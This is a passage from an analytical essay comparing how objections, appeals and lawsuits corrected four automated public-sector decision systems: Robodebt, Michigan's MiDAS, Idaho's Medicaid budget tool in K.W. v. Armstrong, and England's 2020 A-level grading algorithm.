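The department would therefore find an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and demand A$5,200 that she doesn't owe. Averaging is certain to be accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Doyle could disprove the debt with old payslips, but the scheme covered claims from several years earlier, and people didn't always have them.

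People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that average income calculated from tax records did not establish a debt. The department had to prove what the person had earned rather than require her to disprove its figure. Carney made several similar rulings that year.

Each ruling bound the department only in the case before the tribunal. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging in others. It did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions, and could then have gone to a court whose judgment would have settled the law. First-tier decisions were private, so other people with the same kind of debt usually couldn't find out that someone had already challenged one successfully.

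Something similar happened at first in the Federal Court, where Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The department had also taken a tax refund from a second client, Deanna Amato, for a debt that largely disappeared when it checked her actual pay. Her case continued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no valid basis. Eight days before the court made its orders, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

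The department used the method for another 32 months after Carney's first ruling against it. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

A single ruling was enough to put every debt based only on averages in doubt because its reasoning applied to all of them, whereas one successful appeal normally tells us little about other people's cases. An official who only counted reversals might have missed this, since a handful of losses is a tiny share of several hundred thousand debts. Someone with the authority to act on the rulings had to read them.

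The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was unlawful. Better information from claimants would therefore not have been enough to stop the scheme. The commission recommended publishing first-tier decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. If this had been the practice in 2017, a legal aid lawyer could have used Carney's reasoning to help the next client.

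### MiDAS

In Michigan, many people accused of unemployment fraud had trouble even getting to an appeal. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using its MiDAS software in October 2013. Most of the claims it flagged as fraudulent were false alarms, roughly 34,000 in all. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. According to people who later sued, it could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly across the weeks, including weeks after she had lost the job, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period.

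According to a federal appeals court's 2019 judgment in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within 10 days, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency examining the case. The agency sent many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. The notice of fraud that followed didn't explain the facts behind the accusation.

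The claimant then had 30 days to appeal, and an administrative law judge could reverse the finding. But someone who never saw the notice could lose her right to a hearing and learn of the finding only when the state took her wages or tax refund. Michigan added a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, so someone wrongly accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest. According to Huq's essay in Psyche, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million after the software arrived, so the agency had a financial reason not to check closely for mistakes.

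In April 2015 a union and lawyers for claimants sued the agency, and later that year it stopped issuing fully automated findings of fraud. Journalists, state auditors and federal officials were also asking questions, so we can't credit the change to the lawsuit alone. The agency kept the MiDAS software and corrected its policy for how staff used it, although Psyche describes MiDAS as decommissioned in 2015. This change was probably not enough on its own, because staff who worked with the software had also made many false findings.

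The agency settled that lawsuit in 2017, finished reviewing the automated findings the same year, and paid back about $21 million. Unlike appeals, the review reached people who had missed the deadline or never objected.

Compensation for the harm took much longer. Grant Bauserman sued in September 2015, after the state had seized his tax refunds. The agency soon withdrew its finding and returned the money, but he continued the case on behalf of other people. Much of the case concerned the six-month deadline for giving notice of a claim against the state. An appeals court ruled that the period began when the agency sent its fraud notice, so people could lose their claim over a defective notice because they hadn't responded to it in time. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the period began when the state took the money, and in 2022 that the plaintiffs could seek damages. The case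 ended in a $20 million settlement, which Stewart dates to 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

### K.W. v. Armstrong

In January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare over cuts to the Medicaid money that pays for their care at home. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014), an assessor filled in a form of about six pages by hand, covering needs such as help with feeding and toileting, and copied the answers into a computer form. Software then calculated each person's budget.

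The plaintiffs first had to find out why their budgets had fallen. ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties organisation that represents them, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the department claimed the reasons were "trade secrets". The plaintiffs won an injunction that stopped the cuts and made the formulas public, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015. Participants also won the right to copies of their own budget calculations, according to the organisation's *Important Documents*.

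In March 2016 the court ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated due process, and that the notices about budget cuts were inadequate. Many of the people affected would struggle to argue a case alone, so before the department confirmed a cut, the court required it to get a suitable person to commit to helping the participant. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove what anyone's budget should have been. Pi and colleagues consider this focus on procedure a good way around an institution's secrecy, because it moves the argument away from technical details that only the institution knows.

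The two sides then settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to replace the tool and aimed to finish within 24 months. ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) also includes a plan to let participants see every part of the assessment they needed to challenge a cut, and present those parts to a hearing officer. The old tool would stay in use until the new one was ready, but participants could return to their budget from before the disputed assessment if it was higher.

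The department didn't finish in time, and the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) explains why. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments, and the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale (SIS-A). In December 2020 the court set a deadline of June 2022. In 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the SIS-A user's manual so that participants could check whether an assessor had applied it properly. The department was willing to share the manual, but the publisher refused.

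In 2023, the court ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that basing budgets on the assessment while hiding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*, 2025). Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that, under the ruling, the parties could still compromise by agreeing on conditions for disclosing the manual or by giving participants independent assessors who had access to it. But the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to restart its search for a tool.

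Nobody on the working group seems to have foreseen the problem, and the court found that the department had chosen the SIS-A reasonably, so it would be unfair to blame bad faith. A contract guaranteeing access for people who appeal, as Landau and colleagues recommend, might have saved several years.

The department fared worse over another delay, for which the court held it in civil contempt in March 2025. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and the federal Medicaid agency told the department to run the old and new assessments side by side while the conditions on that money lasted. The department decided on its own to wait until those conditions expired in March 2024. The court found that it could have looked for money to run both assessments or asked for a later deadline. The court called the question close and ordered the department only to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers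 for one year of monitoring.

The plaintiffs also wanted a budget from the old tool to apply only to people who chose it. The court refused because further changes to the interim rules would take time away from finding a replacement. After more than 13 years on the case, the judge said that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise agreements meant to reform whole departments.

In the state's account, published in January by the Idaho Legislature (2026), the programme was on course for June 2022 until the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns that spring. The court, however, traced the dispute over the manual to 2021, a year before the deadline, and found no evidence that the department had asked for more time.

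In November 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out the settlement. In September 2025 the department was still holding public sessions on how to choose a new tool, and Pi and colleagues describe the settlement as incomplete in 2026. Yet the ACLU of Idaho lists the case as "Won", Stewart records it as a success in 2016, and the results table by Pi and colleagues includes it among the abandoned systems. The injunction did stop the cuts, and the interim rule limits the harm that the old tool can do, but the model was still in use when the court made its contempt finding, nine years after ruling it unconstitutional.

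### England's A-level grades in 2020

Most university applicants in England take A-levels, usually at 18. When the exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to give each student a grade and to rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the new students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in rank order.

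Suppose 10 per cent of a college's chemistry students usually get an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 20 per cent a D. This year's class has 20 students with similar earlier results, so the algorithm gives it two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked third gets a B, even if her work deserves an A. Ofqual used teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, where past results are a poor guide. Teachers' grades tended to be higher, and private schools had more small classes.

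Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40 per cent of grades below the teachers' assessments, and state schools fared worse, according to Pi and colleagues. An appeal could do little for a student like the one in third place. Her college had to appeal for her. The main grounds were that the college had supplied wrong data or that someone had not followed the procedure, and neither was true in her case. Shortly before results day, the government had promised that mock exam results could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for such appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

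On Monday 17 August, the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm's results. Each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. A few days earlier, Prime Minister Boris Johnson had called the results "robust" and "dependable". Later that month he blamed a "mutant algorithm", although much of what it did was intended, since Ofqual had designed it to keep grades in line with earlier years.

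No court had ruled on the algorithm, though students' lawyers had threatened to sue. The change came quickly for several other reasons. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. University places depended on the grades, so a review that lasted until Christmas would have come too late. Scotland had given up a similar system six days earlier. Most importantly, the teachers' grades were already on file, so the government didn't have to build or buy a replacement. It also had no plans to use the algorithm the next year.

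The correction reached students who had never complained, which avoided the problem that worried Huq, that confident families would win most individual appeals. It also came in time for the results of GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, which were due on 20 August. But nobody could check whether the teachers' grades were fair. The share of A-level entries in England graded A or above rose from about 28 per cent under the algorithm to about 38 per cent, and students whose teachers had marked strictly gained less than those with generous teachers. Universities then had to find room for many more students who had met the conditions of their offers.

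### Comparing the four

| Case | What one person's objection could change | What happened to the system | Time to that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Her own debt, at the tribunal | The government stopped raising debts from averages alone | 32 months after the first tribunal ruling against averaging |
| MiDAS | Her own fraud finding, if she appealed in time | Fraud findings needed staff involvement; the software stayed | About two years after launch |
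| K.W. v. Armstrong | Her own budget, on appeal | The formula became public and interim rules limited cuts; the tool has not been replaced | Unfinished after 14 years |
| A-levels | Very little | The government abandoned the calculated grades | Four days |

Stewart codes all four as successes with full access to evidence, so a correction that took four days gets the same code as one that is still unfinished after 14 years.

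Robodebt's claimants had a better appeal process than the A-level students, but the students got the system changed faster. This may be partly because a working appeal lets an agency settle individual cases without changing its method. When the department reduced Masterton's debt to zero, it corrected the debt but also removed a plaintiff who might have obtained a ruling on the method. The A-level cases could not be settled this way, so the students all had a reason to press for the same change at the same time. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and it would be perverse to make appeals worse to provoke protests. A safer response is to let a tribunal or court rule on the method even after the agency has settled with the individual.

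The institutions also had different financial stakes. The Australian government had counted on Robodebt's savings, and MiDAS brought in penalties, so correcting either one meant giving up money. Ofqual earned nothing from lower grades. This fits Pi and colleagues' finding that institutions weigh what they would lose by giving in, sometimes more heavily than the harm.

Access to evidence had mixed effects. Idaho's plaintiffs would probably not have won in 2016 without the formula. Their later demand for the manual was just as reasonable, but it led to them losing the replacement tool. On results day in England, Ofqual published more than 300 pages about its method. These helped critics explain what was wrong, though students could see the harm without reading them. In Australia, the important evidence, the early legal advice, stayed inside the government until after the scheme had ended.

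### Disputes that leave no record

We know about these cases because they became large enough for courts, journalists or official inquiries to document them. Many failures are never documented. Someone in Doyle's position might pay the A$5,200 because she assumes the government must be right, and her payment would look the same in the accounts as the repayment of a real debt. Failures that an agency quietly fixes are just as hard to find. If a manager at a benefits office reads ten similar complaints, has the software fixed within a week and repays everyone affected, no one has a reason to sue and journalists have little to report.

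Because of these gaps, we can't use the known cases to estimate how often objections correct a system. In a hypothetical group of 100 faulty systems, 10 end up in court or in the news, and institutions fix eight of those after several years. If institutions also quietly repair another 50 within a month and never fix the other 40, the total fixed is 58, most of them quickly. If they quietly repair only five and leave 85 alone, the total is 13. In both situations, a researcher who collected the 10 known cases would find a success rate of 80 per cent and a wait of several years.

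Known cases can also mislead us about causes. Michigan's agency faced a lawsuit, press reports, auditors and federal officials within the same few months of 2015, so we can't separate their effects. The Robodebt record would be much thinner if the royal commission had lacked the power to demand documents and question officials. Without that power, we would still know that the department lost at the tribunal and carried on, but perhaps not that government lawyers had warned against averaging in 2014. A scheme with a few hundred debts would be unlikely to get a royal commission, and the only trace of a successful objection might be a private ruling and a cancelled debt.
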